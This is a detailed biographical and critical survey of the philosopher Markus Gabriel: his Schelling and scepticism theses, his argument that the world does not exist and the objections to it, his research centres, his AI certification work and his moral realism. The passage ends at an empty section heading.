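# Markus Gabriel: his career, books and public role

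## Education, the Schelling thesis and the appointment at Bonn

Markus Gabriel (born 6 April 1980 in Remagen) is a German philosopher. Since 2009 he has been a full professor in Bonn, where his chair covers the theory of knowledge and philosophy from the modern period to the present. He came to the post as a specialist in German Idealism and ancient scepticism. In 2013 he had a bestseller with the claim that the world does not exist, and he became one of the leading figures of New Realism, a movement whose members hold that we can know things as they are. He has since directed research institutes and written on morality, capitalism and artificial intelligence. His popular books draw on technical work that he began in his twenties.

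A German academic career in the humanities traditionally goes from a doctorate to a Habilitation and then a chair. The doctorate requires a thesis and an oral examination. For the Habilitation, some years later, the candidate submits another large piece of research, normally on a different subject, and earns the right to teach the field independently. Universities have traditionally required it of anyone they appoint to a chair, a permanent full professorship (grade W3) with its own staff and field. Since 2002, universities have also had junior professorships, fixed-term posts open to people who have only the doctorate.

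### Studies and doctorate

Gabriel completed his education, wrote his thesis on Schelling and was appointed at Bonn within ten years. According to the University of Bonn's *Prof. Dr. Markus Gabriel (Curriculum Vitae 2024)* (2024), he began in 1999, at 19, at the distance-learning university in Hagen, where he studied philosophy, Greek and modern German literature while doing civilian service, the alternative to military service. He moved to Bonn in 2000 to study much the same subjects, and to Heidelberg in 2002. There he enrolled on a track that led to the doctorate without requiring a Magister, then the usual first degree in the humanities.

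He received his doctorate in May 2005, at 25, during a four-month research stay in Lisbon. Jens Halfwassen, a specialist in Plotinus and the Platonic tradition, was the first examiner and Rüdiger Bubner the second. The examiners unanimously gave both the thesis and the oral exams the top mark, summa cum laude, and Heidelberg awarded the thesis a university prize in December 2006.

Gabriel (2019) recalls in *Transcendental Ontology and Apperceptive Idealism* that the influence of Dieter Henrich and Robert Pippin set the norms at Heidelberg for a respectable reading of Hegel. He wrote his own thesis on Hegel's rival, Schelling.

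### What the thesis argues

Friedrich Wilhelm Joseph Schelling (1775–1854) was one of the three main German Idealists, along with Fichte and Hegel. They adopted Immanuel Kant's idea that the mind gives the known world its form, and tried to get past the limits he had set on knowledge. Schelling became famous young and outlived Hegel by 23 years. He spent the last three decades of his career on a system he presented largely in lectures on mythology and revelation.

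Schelling divided the system into negative and positive philosophy. In negative philosophy, reason works out by thinking alone what anything must be like if it exists. But thinking about a concept cannot show that anything falls under it, so reason eventually reaches a fact of existence that it cannot derive. Schelling called this "unprethinkable" being, meaning being that no thought can precede. Positive philosophy starts from that fact and looks to history and experience for its meaning.

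Schelling treated mythology as historical evidence. Peoples everywhere have had gods, and he thought philosophers had to explain this without reducing myths to allegories or primitive science. He called mythology "tautegorical", meaning that a myth is about exactly what it seems to be about. In his view, people who lived within a mythology experienced their gods as something that happened to them, much as a mood does, rather than choosing them or inferring them to explain thunder.

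The book version of the thesis, *Der Mensch im Mythos* ("Man in Myth"), appeared in 2006. Its three parts cover the unity of being and thinking, man as a consciousness that posits gods, and mythology as a history of self-consciousness. In his review of the book, the Schelling scholar Bruce Matthews reconstructs the argument in detail, roughly as follows.

To think about any particular thing, one must already take it as part of some whole. Nobody can prove that whole as one proves a theorem, because every proof presupposes it. Thinking therefore depends on being, and Gabriel coins the word "ontonomous" for a consciousness that takes its law from being. He contrasts this with the picture he finds in Descartes and Kant, in which a thinking self without a world is the foundation for everything else.

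The dependence was religious in its earliest form. Human beings experienced the world as one great event with themselves at the centre, and experienced what they depended on as divine. The decisive change came in Greece, when Homer and Hesiod gave the gods human form and personality. On Schelling's account, as Gabriel develops it, these gods were an achievement, though critics since antiquity have complained that they were too human. By meeting gods in human shape, people could come to notice that their own consciousness carried the myths. Only after that discovery could philosophy begin as a form of self-knowledge. On this view, human beings acquired self-consciousness over time, through mythology.

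Gabriel then applies the argument to the present. He argues that modern thinkers who look down on myth have an unacknowledged myth of their own, that of "a meaningless world of facts". His target is physicalism, the view that everything that exists is physical, and he describes the physicalist's wish to remove persons from the picture as a way in which persons repress themselves. Gabriel diagnoses physicalism here more than he refutes it, since a physicalist could accept everything he says about Homer and still ask why the history of an idea should count against physics.

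Matthews admired the book for its "refreshing originality" and thought Gabriel the leading voice of a new generation of scholars, but he had serious objections. Gabriel works almost entirely from the negative philosophy and the lectures on mythology, and leaves out the positive philosophy and the lectures on revelation, although Schelling regarded the negative part as a mere preparation for the positive. This weakens Gabriel's claim that his reading of the late system is the key to all of Schelling's work, but it does less harm to his argument about myth, which comes from the lectures he does use. A more fundamental objection is that Gabriel's account of time includes a past and a present but no future, which for Schelling is the most important tense. This is a serious omission if the history of consciousness is supposed to be a history of growing freedom.

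### Scepticism and the Habilitation

From July 2005 to April 2006, Gabriel was a postdoctoral fellow at New York University, where the British philosopher Crispin Wright had invited him. He returned to Heidelberg in May 2006 as a research employee and then became an *Akademischer Rat*, a fixed-term post below the rank of professor. He completed his Habilitation there in July 2008, at 28, with a thesis on scepticism and idealism in antiquity.

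Its target was a 1982 article by Myles Burnyeat, a British historian of ancient philosophy. Burnyeat argued that the Greeks never seriously doubted that a world exists outside the mind. He held that Descartes was the first to do so, and that without this doubt nobody had a reason to become an idealist in the strong sense of holding that only mind exists. In the published version, *Skeptizismus und Idealismus in der Antike*, Gabriel (2009) argues that Burnyeat was wrong on both counts.

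Gabriel turns to Sextus Empiricus, the best-known ancient sceptic, for the doubt about the external world. The Stoics, whom Sextus attacked, thought that the mind knows the world through representations. If so, everything we know about the world might be mistaken, because we can never compare our representations with the things themselves. The existence of an external world becomes a hypothesis that we can justify only by claiming the direct access that the theory rules out. A smaller Greek school, the Cyrenaics, accepted something close to this conclusion and said that we grasp only our own private impressions. On Gabriel's reading, Sextus did not accept it himself but used the Cyrenaics to show the Stoics that their theory leads there.

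Burnyeat could reply that ancient scepticism was a way of life, and that people who have to act must stop doubting somewhere. Gabriel answers that the sceptic can act on custom, without any certainty about external things. But he thinks the sceptical way of life fails in the end. Sextus promised peace of mind to those who gave up the search for absolute truth and simply lived. To cure people of metaphysics, however, a sceptic must be able to tell a life infected by it from a healthy one, and that requires a theory of life, which he has renounced. He therefore stays restless, trying to cure others without reaching the peace of mind he promises them.

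Gabriel's main example of an idealist is Plotinus, the third-century founder of Neoplatonism. In Gabriel's reading, Plotinus built on the sceptic's argument that a mind cannot reach a material world outside itself, by suggesting that the soul's own striving may produce the appearance of such a world. Gabriel calls this approach "integrative anti-scepticism", a term he borrows from Dietmar Heidemann, and also finds it in the German Idealists.

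How far this counts against Burnyeat depends on the definition of idealism. Gabriel also makes the much broader claim that ancient philosophy as a whole began from an idealist assumption, that only thought has access to true being. This is weaker than the claim that only mind exists, and Gabriel grants that Parmenides, one of his chief examples, was not a subjective idealist. Burnyeat could accept the broad claim and keep his thesis, so the case against him rests mostly on Sextus and Plotinus. Gail Fine and others had already disputed Burnyeat's view of Sextus in print.

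In both theses Gabriel asks whether thinking can account for its own contact with reality, although the subject of the second looks remote from Schelling. He connects the two through Kant in the introduction to the 2009 book. Kant had said that we know things only as they appear to us, never as they are in themselves. Fichte, Schelling and Hegel all asked how anyone could know *that*, since drawing the line between appearance and reality already requires some grasp of both sides. Gabriel gives his own answer in *An den Grenzen der Erkenntnistheorie* ("At the Limits of Epistemology", 2008). He concedes that the sceptic has proved objective knowledge to be necessarily finite, but he treats this as a boundary of epistemology rather than a dead end.

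### From New York to the Bonn chair

In July 2008, the month of his Habilitation, Gabriel became a tenure-track assistant professor at the New School for Social Research in New York. Within a year he was offered tenure and promotion to associate professor. According to the English CV on the Center for Science and Thought's page *Prof. Dr. Markus Gabriel*, he declined the offer in favour of Bonn. He started there in July 2009, at 29.

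Biographies of Gabriel often add that his appointment at Bonn made him the youngest philosophy professor in Germany. Edge's *Markus Gabriel*, a contributor page on an American website for scientists and thinkers, says he became "Germany's youngest philosophy professor". CUHK's *Markus Gabriel*, a page from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, where he was a visiting professor in 2021, has the narrower "youngest full university professor in philosophy". Redneragentur's *Prof. Dr. Markus Gabriel*, a speakers' agency profile, makes the same claim as CUHK. None of the three cites a source or compares him with anyone else, and their sentences are similar enough that they may well go back to a single text.

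Gabriel does not make the claim in his University of Bonn CV, although the CV is detailed enough to include jobs he turned down. The journalist Klaus Lüber (2026), in *Does the world even exist?*, mentions the professorship at 29 and the media's label "wunderkind", but not the claim.

His age is not in doubt, and the ranking is plausible for full professors, since German academics usually reach a first full professorship at around forty. The wording on Edge is more likely to be wrong, because it also covers junior professors, who need no Habilitation and can hold their posts before thirty. Both versions compare him only with philosophers who held posts in 2009. The claim would be false for all of German history, since Schelling became a professor at Jena in 1798, at 23.

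### Two early books in English

By the end of 2009 Gabriel had published six books, including *Mythology, Madness, and Laughter* (2009) with Slavoj Žižek, the Slovenian philosopher known for reading Hegel through psychoanalysis. The book consists of a joint introduction and separate essays. Gabriel's essay extends the argument of his thesis from ancient myth to reasoning in general. He argues that people give reasons within some framework, and that the framework cannot explain its own existence, which is a brute fact that could have been otherwise. In that sense, he says, all reflection has a "mythological" remainder.

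In his review of *Mythology, Madness, and Laughter*, Espen Hammer complained of "bold declarations" and "sweeping generalities". He also raised a strong objection to the argument itself. To see that our whole way of thinking is contingent, we would have to look at it from outside, which Gabriel himself says nobody can do. Hammer prefers the lesson he draws from Wittgenstein, that it makes no sense to ask from inside our practices what grounds them. Gabriel can reply that we detect the limit from within, as a lack, but Hammer anticipated this and thought that even a sense of lack appeals to an outside standpoint.

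Gabriel states his position more carefully in *Transcendental Ontology* (2011). In his review, Federico Orsini (2012) read its three essays less as a history of what the Idealists said than as a defence of a programme that uses their texts. The title joins two inquiries that many readers of Kant keep apart. Transcendental inquiry concerns what makes knowledge of objects possible, and ontology concerns what exists. On the usual reading, Kant gave up ontology for transcendental inquiry. Gabriel replies that philosophers who reflect on knowledge cannot avoid ontology, because they refer to thoughts, judgements and a subject who makes them, and these exist too. He thinks Schelling saw the consequences better than Hegel did. Hegel wanted the whole order of thought to be necessary, while Schelling held that the existence of any such order is contingent.

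Sebastian Gardner reviewed *Transcendental Ontology* for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* in 2013. He called Gabriel's view original and "of extremely high interest", and judged the book the fullest presentation of it in English so far. He also found the book so compressed that a reader sometimes seems to have walked in on a conversation already underway. He noted that although Gabriel wants to avoid old-fashioned metaphysics, he ends up committed to the idea that reality refers to itself through human thought, which puts him nearer to Neoplatonism than to the sober modern readings of Hegel. Gardner did not count this as a fault. He wrote that a naturalist who wants to escape the argument would have to declare scepticism a non-problem from the start, which he regarded as a refusal to do epistemology. Many naturalists would readily declare this, so the argument has force mainly for readers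 who already think the sceptic deserves an answer.

Gardner also picked out the phrase "fields of sense", which Gabriel used to restate Schelling's theory of being without its theology. By the time the review appeared, Gabriel had made the phrase the central term of a bestseller.

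## The argument that the world does not exist

### New Realism and its opponents

In *Warum es die Welt nicht gibt* ("Why the World Does Not Exist"), Gabriel (2013) dates the start of New Realism to 23 June 2011, at about half past one, when he had lunch in Naples with the Italian philosopher Maurizio Ferraris. Ferraris's fuller account appears in a review of *Fields of Sense* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*. They had come from a seminar at the Italian Institute for Philosophical Studies. Gabriel was setting up an international centre for philosophy in Bonn and wanted to open it with a big conference. Ferraris told him that the right title would be "New Realism".

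Six American philosophers had already called themselves New Realists in the 1910s, as Laureano Ralón notes in his introduction to Gabriel and Priest's *Everything and Nothing* (2022). Gabriel's co-author, the logician Graham Priest, has remarked that analytic philosophers turned against anti-realism long before their continental colleagues did. But the recent movement drew on both traditions. *Der Neue Realismus*, a volume that Gabriel edited in 2014, has contributions from Ferraris and Umberto Eco alongside Hilary Putnam, John Searle and Paul Boghossian.

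Ferraris was tired of postmodernism and of the belief that language, conceptual schemes and the media construct everything. Gabriel calls this belief constructivism and blames Kant for it. He illustrates it with the writer Heinrich von Kleist's image of people with green glass for eyes, who could never tell whether the green belonged to the things they saw or to their eyes. Gabriel says the postmodernists added that we wear many pairs of glasses, including science, politics and social convention.

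He also opposes the view that only the natural sciences describe reality. He objects that if nothing existed except what a scalpel, a microscope or a brain scanner can reveal, then numbers, dreams and the Federal Republic of Germany would not exist. He calls any theory of reality as a whole "metaphysics", and treats the scientific world-view as another example.

Gabriel compares the three positions using the example of Vesuvius. Astrid looks at the volcano from Sorrento, while Gabriel and his reader look at it from Naples. The metaphysician counts one real object, the volcano. The constructivist counts three, one for each observer, and holds that we can know nothing behind them. Gabriel counts at least four, the volcano and the three views of it, because how it looks from Sorrento is as much a fact as that it is a volcano. A physicalist could agree that the views are real and add that they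 are events in three brains, so the example is a stronger objection to constructivism than to physicalism.

### Fields of sense

Gabriel begins with what he calls object domains. Each domain contains objects of a certain kind, connected by certain rules. The natural numbers, for example, are connected by the laws of arithmetic. For Gabriel, the universe is only the domain that natural scientists investigate by experiment. A physicist can measure how fast an office chair rolls, but physics does not study civil servants and their paperwork as such.

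Gabriel moves from domains to fields of sense by borrowing the logician Gottlob Frege's idea of "sense". The expressions "2 + 2" and "3 + 1" present the same number in different ways, and Frege called each way of presenting it a "sense". For Gabriel, a sense is the way an object appears, and a field of sense is a domain in which objects appear in a particular way. His left hand, for example, is a hand, a collection of atoms or a tool for eating, depending on the field.

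Existence then belongs to fields more than to things. To say that horses exist is to say that horses appear in some field. In a later article, *The Meaning of "Existence" and the Contingency of Sense* (2014), he defines existence as a field's property of not being empty.

### The argument step by step

Gabriel gives the argument partly in prose and partly in diagrams of boxes within boxes. It can be set out as follows.

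1. To exist is to appear in a field of sense.
2. The world, if there is one, includes everything. It would therefore be the field in which all other fields appear.
3. By step 1, the world exists only if it appears in some field. Call this field S1.
4. Suppose S1 is one field among others, with S2 and S3 beside it. The world appears in S1 and everything appears in the world, so S2 and S3 appear inside S1 as well. They would then exist twice, once in the world and once beside it. But nothing exists beside the world.
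5. S1 must also appear in the world, since everything does. The world then contains S1, which contains the world, and so on without end. Gabriel concludes that the world inside S1 is not the same as the world around it.
6. Suppose instead that the world appears in itself. It would then be one item among the things it contains, and Gabriel denies that something all-encompassing can be that.
7. No other field is available, so the world does not exist.

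He supports the sixth step with a comparison. We never see our own visual field, only things in it. Even a perfectly detailed painting of the whole field would be just another thing in view.

Gabriel also argues that the world cannot exist merely as something we think about. A thought about the world is one small event in it, like a rain shower or a toothache, so what we grasp through that thought is less than the whole. He infers that thoughts about the world as a whole have no object and are neither true nor false.

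He also argues that there are infinitely many fields. If a single blue cube were all that existed, it would have no field to appear in, so by step 1 it would not exist. The cube needs a field, that field needs another to appear in, and there can be no last field, because it would be the world.

### Unicorns, trolls and everything else

On this theory, the question "Do unicorns exist?" is incomplete because it doesn't specify where. Unicorns exist in mythology because they appear there, but they don't exist in zoology because they are not among the animals zoologists study. These answers don't contradict each other, since they are about different fields. In the book, Gabriel says that there are unicorns in police uniforms on the far side of the moon because they exist in the thought he has just had, though nobody could travel there and photograph them.

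Fields can also lie inside one another without sharing their contents. Norse mythology exists in Norway and trolls exist in Norse mythology, but no trolls live in Norway. Gabriel uses this to answer an old puzzle. Someone who says that trolls do not exist seems to be talking about trolls, and so to be granting that there are some. Gabriel answers that the speaker is only denying that trolls appear in a particular field, and they may still exist in another.

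Gabriel therefore denies only that there is one whole to which everything belongs, and hence that anyone could have a theory of that whole. Planets, galaxies and black holes still exist, and so does the universe as physicists understand it. Most things exist without anyone noticing them. He leaves it to experience and the sciences to determine which fields there are.

On this view, it takes very little for something to exist. A physicalist could agree that unicorns exist "in mythology" and mean only that people have told stories about them. Gabriel's position differs from the physicalist's only because he holds that a unicorn in a myth exists in as full a sense as a horse in a stable. The unicorn example illustrates this claim but does not prove it.

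### Can a whole contain itself?

Most of the argument's problems are in step 6. Hill (2015), in *Markus Gabriel Against the World*, examines a thought experiment that Gabriel uses to support this step, in which the only domains are chemistry, biology and French studies. The world is not a chemical object, a living thing or a piece of French literature, so it belongs to none of them and does not exist. Hill replies that this begs the question because it leaves out the possibility that the world belongs to itself, though he thinks the intuition behind the thought experiment may be sound. But self-containment is not always absurd. A list of all lists ought to include itself, and some set theories, which are consistent if ordinary set theory is, allow a set to be its own member.

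Priest argues that the world is itself an object. He is best known for arguing that some contradictions are true, but he can begin his defense without them. For him the world is the sum of all objects, the whole that has every object as a part. Barbalho (2024), in *Contradictions and emptiness all the way down?*, quotes his claim that the standard theory of parts and wholes is free of paradox because it can be proved consistent. The set of all sets, by contrast, does lead to contradictions. In the standard theory everything is trivially a part of itself. Priest goes further and holds that the world can be a *proper* part of itself, in the sense that a wheel is part of a car. He thinks Gabriel tacitly assumes that nothing can be a proper part of itself.

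Gabriel and Priest agree on much. Priest likes the idea, familiar to him from Buddhist philosophy, that things are what they are through their relations to other things. But he thinks that all these relations ultimately form a single field.

Gabriel has two replies. The first, which Hill reports from *Fields of Sense* (2015), is that a mere heap is not enough. To speak of all fields *together*, we need at least some minimal unity that groups them, and that gives us a unified whole that again has to appear somewhere. Second, Gabriel asks how anyone could have such a whole in mind, since we can pick out many of its parts only by description, without knowing which things they are. Priest answers that he uses a name for it, "e", just as he uses the name "Markus Gabriel".

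Barbalho thinks Priest wins this exchange. Priest may well be right about reference, but being able to name a thing does not show that it exists, especially on Priest's own view that some objects do not exist. Gabriel attacks that view in *Saying What is Not*, arguing that it leaves us with no regular way of answering questions about existence. Barbalho also reads Gabriel as a sort of sceptic for whom everything is false or mere representation, which is hard to reconcile with Gabriel's theory that we know things as they are.

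The main disagreement is over whether things can make up a whole when nothing groups them. Priest thinks that any objects whatever have a sum, while Gabriel thinks that things belong together only through a sense. The argument as it stands gives someone who agrees with Priest no reason to accept step 6.

### Is existing the same as appearing in a field?

The first step is also open to doubt. Mapping Ignorance's *Does the world exist?* (2025) objects that "field of sense" is too anthropocentric a notion to explain existence. We understand what it means for there to be things nobody has ever thought about or ever will, so their existence cannot consist in a meaning they have for anyone. Gabriel had already written in 2013 that most things appear without our noticing, and in *Fields of Sense* he calls appearing "fairly inhuman". This answers the objection as stated, but it makes "appearing"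 and "sense" much harder to understand, because the reader now has to conceive of something appearing without appearing to anybody.

Gabriel prefers to make his opponents explain what *they* mean by existence. Modern logicians answer that to say horses exist is to say that the number of horses is not zero. Gabriel calls this perverse, arguing that "whether" and "how many" are different questions. His objection is hasty, since "at least one" answers both.

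The argument also depends more on its definition of existence than it seems to. If existing always means being inside something further, then a largest thing is ruled out almost from the start. Anyone who doesn't think that existing means having a place can reject the argument at step 1.

Hill's own objection is that Gabriel cannot state his conclusion. Saying that the world does not exist means that no field contains it, which is a claim about all fields. Gabriel forbids such claims, because "all fields" taken together would be the world. He allows us to generalise only within limits, as when we say there is no beer and mean none in the fridge. But then his denial covers only the fields within those limits, and the world might exist in a field outside them.

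Eduardo Luft had raised a version of this objection. Gabriel replied that we can deny the existence of a round square without referring to one, and that the same goes for the world. The reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* found his answers to such objections satisfying. Hill does not, and he seems to be right about the round square. We can deny that anything is a round square without "anything" covering a round square, but when we deny that anything is the world, "anything" has to range over everything there is, which Gabriel says we cannot talk about. Hill suggests giving up only the grand, necessary totality of the metaphysicians and keeping a modest one that is finite, open and contingent. That would let us say "the world does not exist", but we would have to admit a world of some sort.

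The debate has continued in *Markus Gabriel's New Realism* (2024), edited by Jan Voosholz, the first collection devoted to his version of the position.

### A philosophical bestseller

Gabriel wrote the 2013 book for readers with no training in philosophy. He defines his terms in a glossary and takes many of his examples from films and television. One source is the sitcom *Seinfeld*, and he says the resemblance of its title to *Sinnfeld*, the German for "field of sense", is no accident. According to the blurb of the English edition, *Why the World Does Not Exist* (2015), the book sold over 40,000 copies in Germany in its first few weeks. This marketing figure is consistent with the German publisher, Ullstein, reaching an eighth printing in 2013. Edge puts the number of translations at 14.

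Much of the German press was enthusiastic. *Die Literarische Welt* called the book a "gripping thriller", as quoted by the bookseller Schweitzer Online. The broadcaster SWR called Gabriel a shooting star of contemporary philosophy, and the *Frankfurter Allgemeine* and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* praised his verve and force.

A hostile article in Jungle World, a left-wing weekly, quoted these last three phrases to make fun of them. It compared experiencing Gabriel to fresh castor oil and called him a "kecker Konformist", a cheeky conformist. According to the article, his achievements were being Germany's youngest philosophy professor and writing a book with Žižek.

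### The theory after the bestseller

*Fields of Sense* presents the technical version of the argument, for philosophers. Its two halves are called "Negative Ontology" and "Positive Ontology". The Canadian Society for Continental Philosophy's review, *Markus Gabriel, Fields of Sense* (2015), interprets these titles as a reference to Schelling's negative and positive philosophy. Gabriel now separates ontology, the study of what "existence" means, from metaphysics, the theory of everything as a whole. He calls his view of metaphysics "meta-metaphysical nihilism", meaning that metaphysicians are literally talking about nothing.

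Gabriel holds that most fields exist without anyone constructing them, and that they are not perspectives. They exert a force on objects that enter them, much as a magnet does on iron filings. The same thing can be an object in one field and a field for other objects, and which role it has depends only on the particular case.

The largest change is Gabriel's claim that appearing is not the same thing everywhere, so that what it takes to exist differs from field to field. This answers a possible objection, that "to exist is to appear in a field" is the sort of universal principle he claims to do without. Hill thinks the answer makes matters worse. If there are many kinds of existence, Gabriel has to show that the world lacks every one of them, including those he has not thought of, but his own position does not allow him to make claims about them all.

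*Sense, Nonsense, and Subjectivity* (2024) moves from fields to the people who think about them, and links being a subject to being able to get things wrong. Gabriel had already described error in 2013 as a kind of misplacement, in which someone who believes that trolls live in Norway has put them in the wrong field.

### The self and the brain

In *Ich ist nicht Gehirn* ("I Am Not a Brain", 2015), Gabriel applied his realism to the mind. It was the second of three popular books, followed by *Der Sinn des Denkens* in 2018. He argues against what he calls neurocentrism, the view that a self is simply a brain. He accepts that nobody can think without a brain, but denies that this makes the brain and the mind the same thing. In his view, people live by ideas of who they are, for instance as citizens or believers. They get these ideas from history and from one another, and a neuroscientist cannot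 find them by studying nerve cells.

His 2014 essay *Existenz, realistisch gedacht* makes a more pointed argument, aimed at the claim that the brain constructs the world we experience out of electrical impulses. We know about brains through experience too, from scans and dissections. If experience is a construction, Gabriel argues, then so is the brain we know from it, and there may be no real brain to do the constructing. This works against anyone who says that the brain makes up its world, but not against a physicalist who says that brains mostly detect what is there.

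Such a physicalist can also use Gabriel's own example against him. Gabriel says that his left hand is a hand in one field and a collection of atoms in another, but is the same thing in both. The self and the brain might likewise be one thing that appears differently to its owner and to a neurologist. Neuroscientists would then never come across a citizen for the same reason that physicists never come across a hand. Gabriel's example of Gustav von Aschenbach, the hero of Thomas Mann's *Death in Venice*, is different, because Aschenbach exists in the novella but is not a collection of atoms in any field. To refute neurocentrism, Gabriel would have to show that a self is more like Aschenbach than like a hand, and his theory of fields is not enough to establish that.

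## The institutes in Bonn, Hamburg and Kyoto, and the case for ethical capitalism

### Two centres in Bonn

The centre that Gabriel was planning when he had lunch with Ferraris in 2011 became the International Centre for Philosophy NRW (the state of North Rhine-Westphalia) at the University of Bonn. He has directed the centre since 2012. According to his University of Bonn CV, he turned down the directorship of the Helsinki Collegium for Advanced Studies in 2017 and a chair at Heidelberg in 2019.

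Gabriel says he has raised more than ten million euros in research funding since his Heidelberg days. Seven million came from two Humboldt professorships, which German universities use to recruit leading researchers from abroad. One was for theoretical philosophy and hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation. The other led to a new chair in the applied ethics of AI, which Aimee van Wynsberghe holds. A Humboldt professorship funds its holder's work, so the total reflects what Gabriel has done for philosophy at Bonn more than the size of his own projects.

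In 2017 Gabriel and Ulf-G. Meißner, a theoretical nuclear physicist, founded the Center for Science and Thought, which works on questions that involve both philosophy and the natural sciences. CUHK calls them co-directors, but the centre's staff page lists Gabriel as director and Meißner as his deputy.

Members of the Center for Science and Thought did much of the work on its publication list separately. Meißner and other physicists have studied how far certain constants of nature could differ before stars stopped making enough carbon for life. Other members write about the ethics of sending messages to extraterrestrials or train small language models in Portuguese.

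The joint work is closer to the centre's purpose. In 2021 Gabriel and Jan Voosholz edited a volume on top-down causation, the idea that a whole can act on its own parts, as a mind would if a decision changed what the neurons do. Meißner and his colleague Thomas Luu contributed a chapter on emergence. In 2020 the two physicists had published a reply, with "Misconceptions" in its title, to George Ellis, a cosmologist and prominent defender of top-down causation. Gabriel evidently didn't choose a physicist who would simply support the anti-reductionist side.

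Gabriel also co-authored a study of people who have had a hemispherotomy, an operation that disconnects one half of the brain to stop severe epileptic seizures. The team found that the isolated half still has activity in the default-mode network, a set of regions that are active together when a person is at rest. It remains unclear whether that half, which cannot speak or move the body, is conscious. If it is, that would be awkward for Gabriel's view that people get their idea of who they are from history and from one another. He could answer that something can be conscious without being a self.

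### Certifying artificial intelligence

In 2019 Gabriel and twelve co-authors published a white paper on certifying AI. The group included philosophers, computer scientists and a law professor. The paper appeared with the Fraunhofer Institute for Intelligent Analysis and Information Systems (IAIS), an applied research institute near Bonn, and an English version, *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence*, followed in 2020. An independent inspector would check an AI system against published criteria, much as inspectors do for lifts and boilers. *Trustworthy Use of Artificial Intelligence* sets out the areas those criteria should cover.

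Members of the centre have since worked on particular criteria, writing about how to measure an AI system's environmental impact, unintended surveillance, and how to test systems that decide who gets a small personal loan. The loan case shows why inspectors need a common standard. A bank's algorithm might approve the same share of applicants from two groups, or it might make mistakes about each group at the same low rate. When the groups repay at different rates, it generally can't do both. A certificate of fairness therefore means little unless it specifies which kind of fairness the inspector measured.

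The centre's largest project on digital technology, "Desirable Digitalisation", began in 2021 and studies what kinds of digital technology a society should want. Gabriel and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge won about 3.8 million euros for it from Stiftung Mercator, a private German foundation. Gabriel is editing one of the project's planned results, a book on sustainable AI and space exploration, with van Wynsberghe and Chelsea Haramia. The centre has also hosted a series of visiting professors. Ferraris spent half of 2023 at the Center for Science and Thought, and David Gunkel, an American philosopher of technology, has since come from Chicago on a Mercator visiting professorship.

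### Moral facts

In *Moralischer Fortschritt in dunklen Zeiten* ("Moral Progress in Dark Times", 2020), Gabriel defends moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes about them. An inspector who checks a loan algorithm for fairness assumes a narrower version of this, that there is something to get right about fairness. Gabriel also holds that people can find out which moral claims are true and that these claims hold for every culture, which is why the subtitle refers to universal values.

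The idea of progress is a reason to be a moral realist. Suppose slavery was wrong only because people came to disapprove of it. Then the early abolitionists, who condemned it when most people around them did not, were mistaken at the time, and abolition was a change of taste. To say that they were right all along, one needs a standard independent of public opinion. A relativist can reply that abolition was progress by *our* standards, but a future society that brought slavery back could also call that progress by its own standards.

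New Realism removes one common obstacle to this view. Many philosophers doubt that there are moral facts because no instrument could detect them, and Gabriel denies that a thing must be detectable by instruments to exist. But on his theory it takes very little for something to exist. If unicorns exist in mythology, then a duty to kill one's brother's murderer exists in the code of a blood feud, and a duty not to kill him exists in modern law. Gabriel needs to say that only one of these duties really binds anybody, but his theory of fields gives him no basis for saying so.

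He returned to the subject in *Moralische Tatsachen* ("Moral Facts", 2025), a book on why such facts exist and how we can know them. Knowing them may be the harder part, because two people can agree on every medical detail of an assisted suicide and still disagree about whether it was wrong, and no experiment will settle the matter. Disagreement alone doesn't show that there is no truth, since people once disagreed about the shape of the earth, but it does mean that a realist needs to explain how we can look for it.

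According to *Values for Tomorrow*, an announcement from the New Institute in Hamburg, which Gabriel was about to join, the message of his 2020 book is that moral progress is possible, but only if we work together to find out what we should and should not do.

The book appeared in the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic. Gabriel argued that the crisis had exposed nationalistic narcissism, racist prejudice and the failures of governments around the world. He also thought it had shown scientists, politicians, businesses and civil society working together on morally difficult and economically costly decisions.

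The example supports him only in part. A virologist can estimate how many infections a school closure will prevent, but not how much a lost year of school should count against them. That is a moral question, as Gabriel would insist, but that doesn't mean it has one correct answer. Governments with good scientific advice answered it differently. In the spring of 2020, Sweden kept its primary schools open while Germany closed its own. A realist can say that one government was wrong, or that their circumstances differed, but cooperation between experts and politicians was not enough to show which.

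Gabriel calls the larger project a "new Enlightenment". In May 2023 he lectured on it at the University of Tokyo, which described it in a report as an attempt to move beyond the Eurocentric Enlightenment of the past at a time of unprecedented environmental problems. In November 2024 the German Federal Chancellery published his essay on moral progress and the new Enlightenment. The same year, he contributed to a book on social cohesion edited by Winfried Kretschmann, then premier of Baden-Württemberg.

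### The New Institute in Hamburg

The New Institute gave Gabriel a chance to try out this kind of cooperation. Scholars could live and work there alongside people from politics, business, the media and the arts. Erck Rickmers, a Hamburg entrepreneur who had sat in the city's parliament, paid for the institute. He had set up a foundation in 2016, which first funded research centres in Berlin, Cambridge, Venice and Santa Barbara. In *Director's Foreword*, the founding director, Wilhelm Krull, recalls that Rickmers visited him in the spring of 2019 and that they agreed almost at once. They wanted to give some of the brightest minds time to rethink society's values, and with them its democratic and economic practices.

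Gabriel arrived in October 2021 as a senior fellow and head of "The Foundations of Value and Values", a programme on what system of values could be sustained in the 21st century. *Towards a New Enlightenment* (2022), which he wrote with Horn, Krull, Katsman and others, argues that the humanities should help to shape the future, in collaboration with other disciplines and with people outside universities.

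In 2022 Gabriel became academic director of The New Institute together with Anna Katsman. That October the fellows moved into the Warburg Ensemble, a group of 19th-century townhouses with room for 35 of them. In the institute's *Annual Report Academic Year 2022–2023*, the two directors wrote of "nested crises", meaning that present crises are so entangled that nobody can deal with them one at a time. In the *Academic Year 2023/2024 Annual Report*, they described their goal as "re-coupling" parts of society that have become separated, such as economics and ethics. People from outside academia were to take part from the beginning, instead of receiving the results at the end.

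That year the institute ran five programmes, on subjects from Black feminism to the government of the "planetary commons". Gabriel and Katsman counted more than 50 academic publications and 86 events. One group in the programme on polarised debates analysed over 12,000 news articles and five million Twitter posts about climate protests in Germany. It found that debates about the Last Generation, whose members blocked traffic, drew more attention and more hostility than debates about Fridays for Future.

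Another group built an online discussion platform with a Berlin partner and used a language model as a moderator. In early results, the model was faster than human moderators and better at spotting people who weren't listening, but users responded more to the humans. In an American experiment with more than 1,000 participants, articles about solutions to climate change left readers more hopeful and more willing to join a discussion than articles about conflict did.

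This is useful social science, and the platform did involve an outside partner. But researchers could have done most of this work at an ordinary university, and it falls well short of a new system of values.

### Why the fellowships ended

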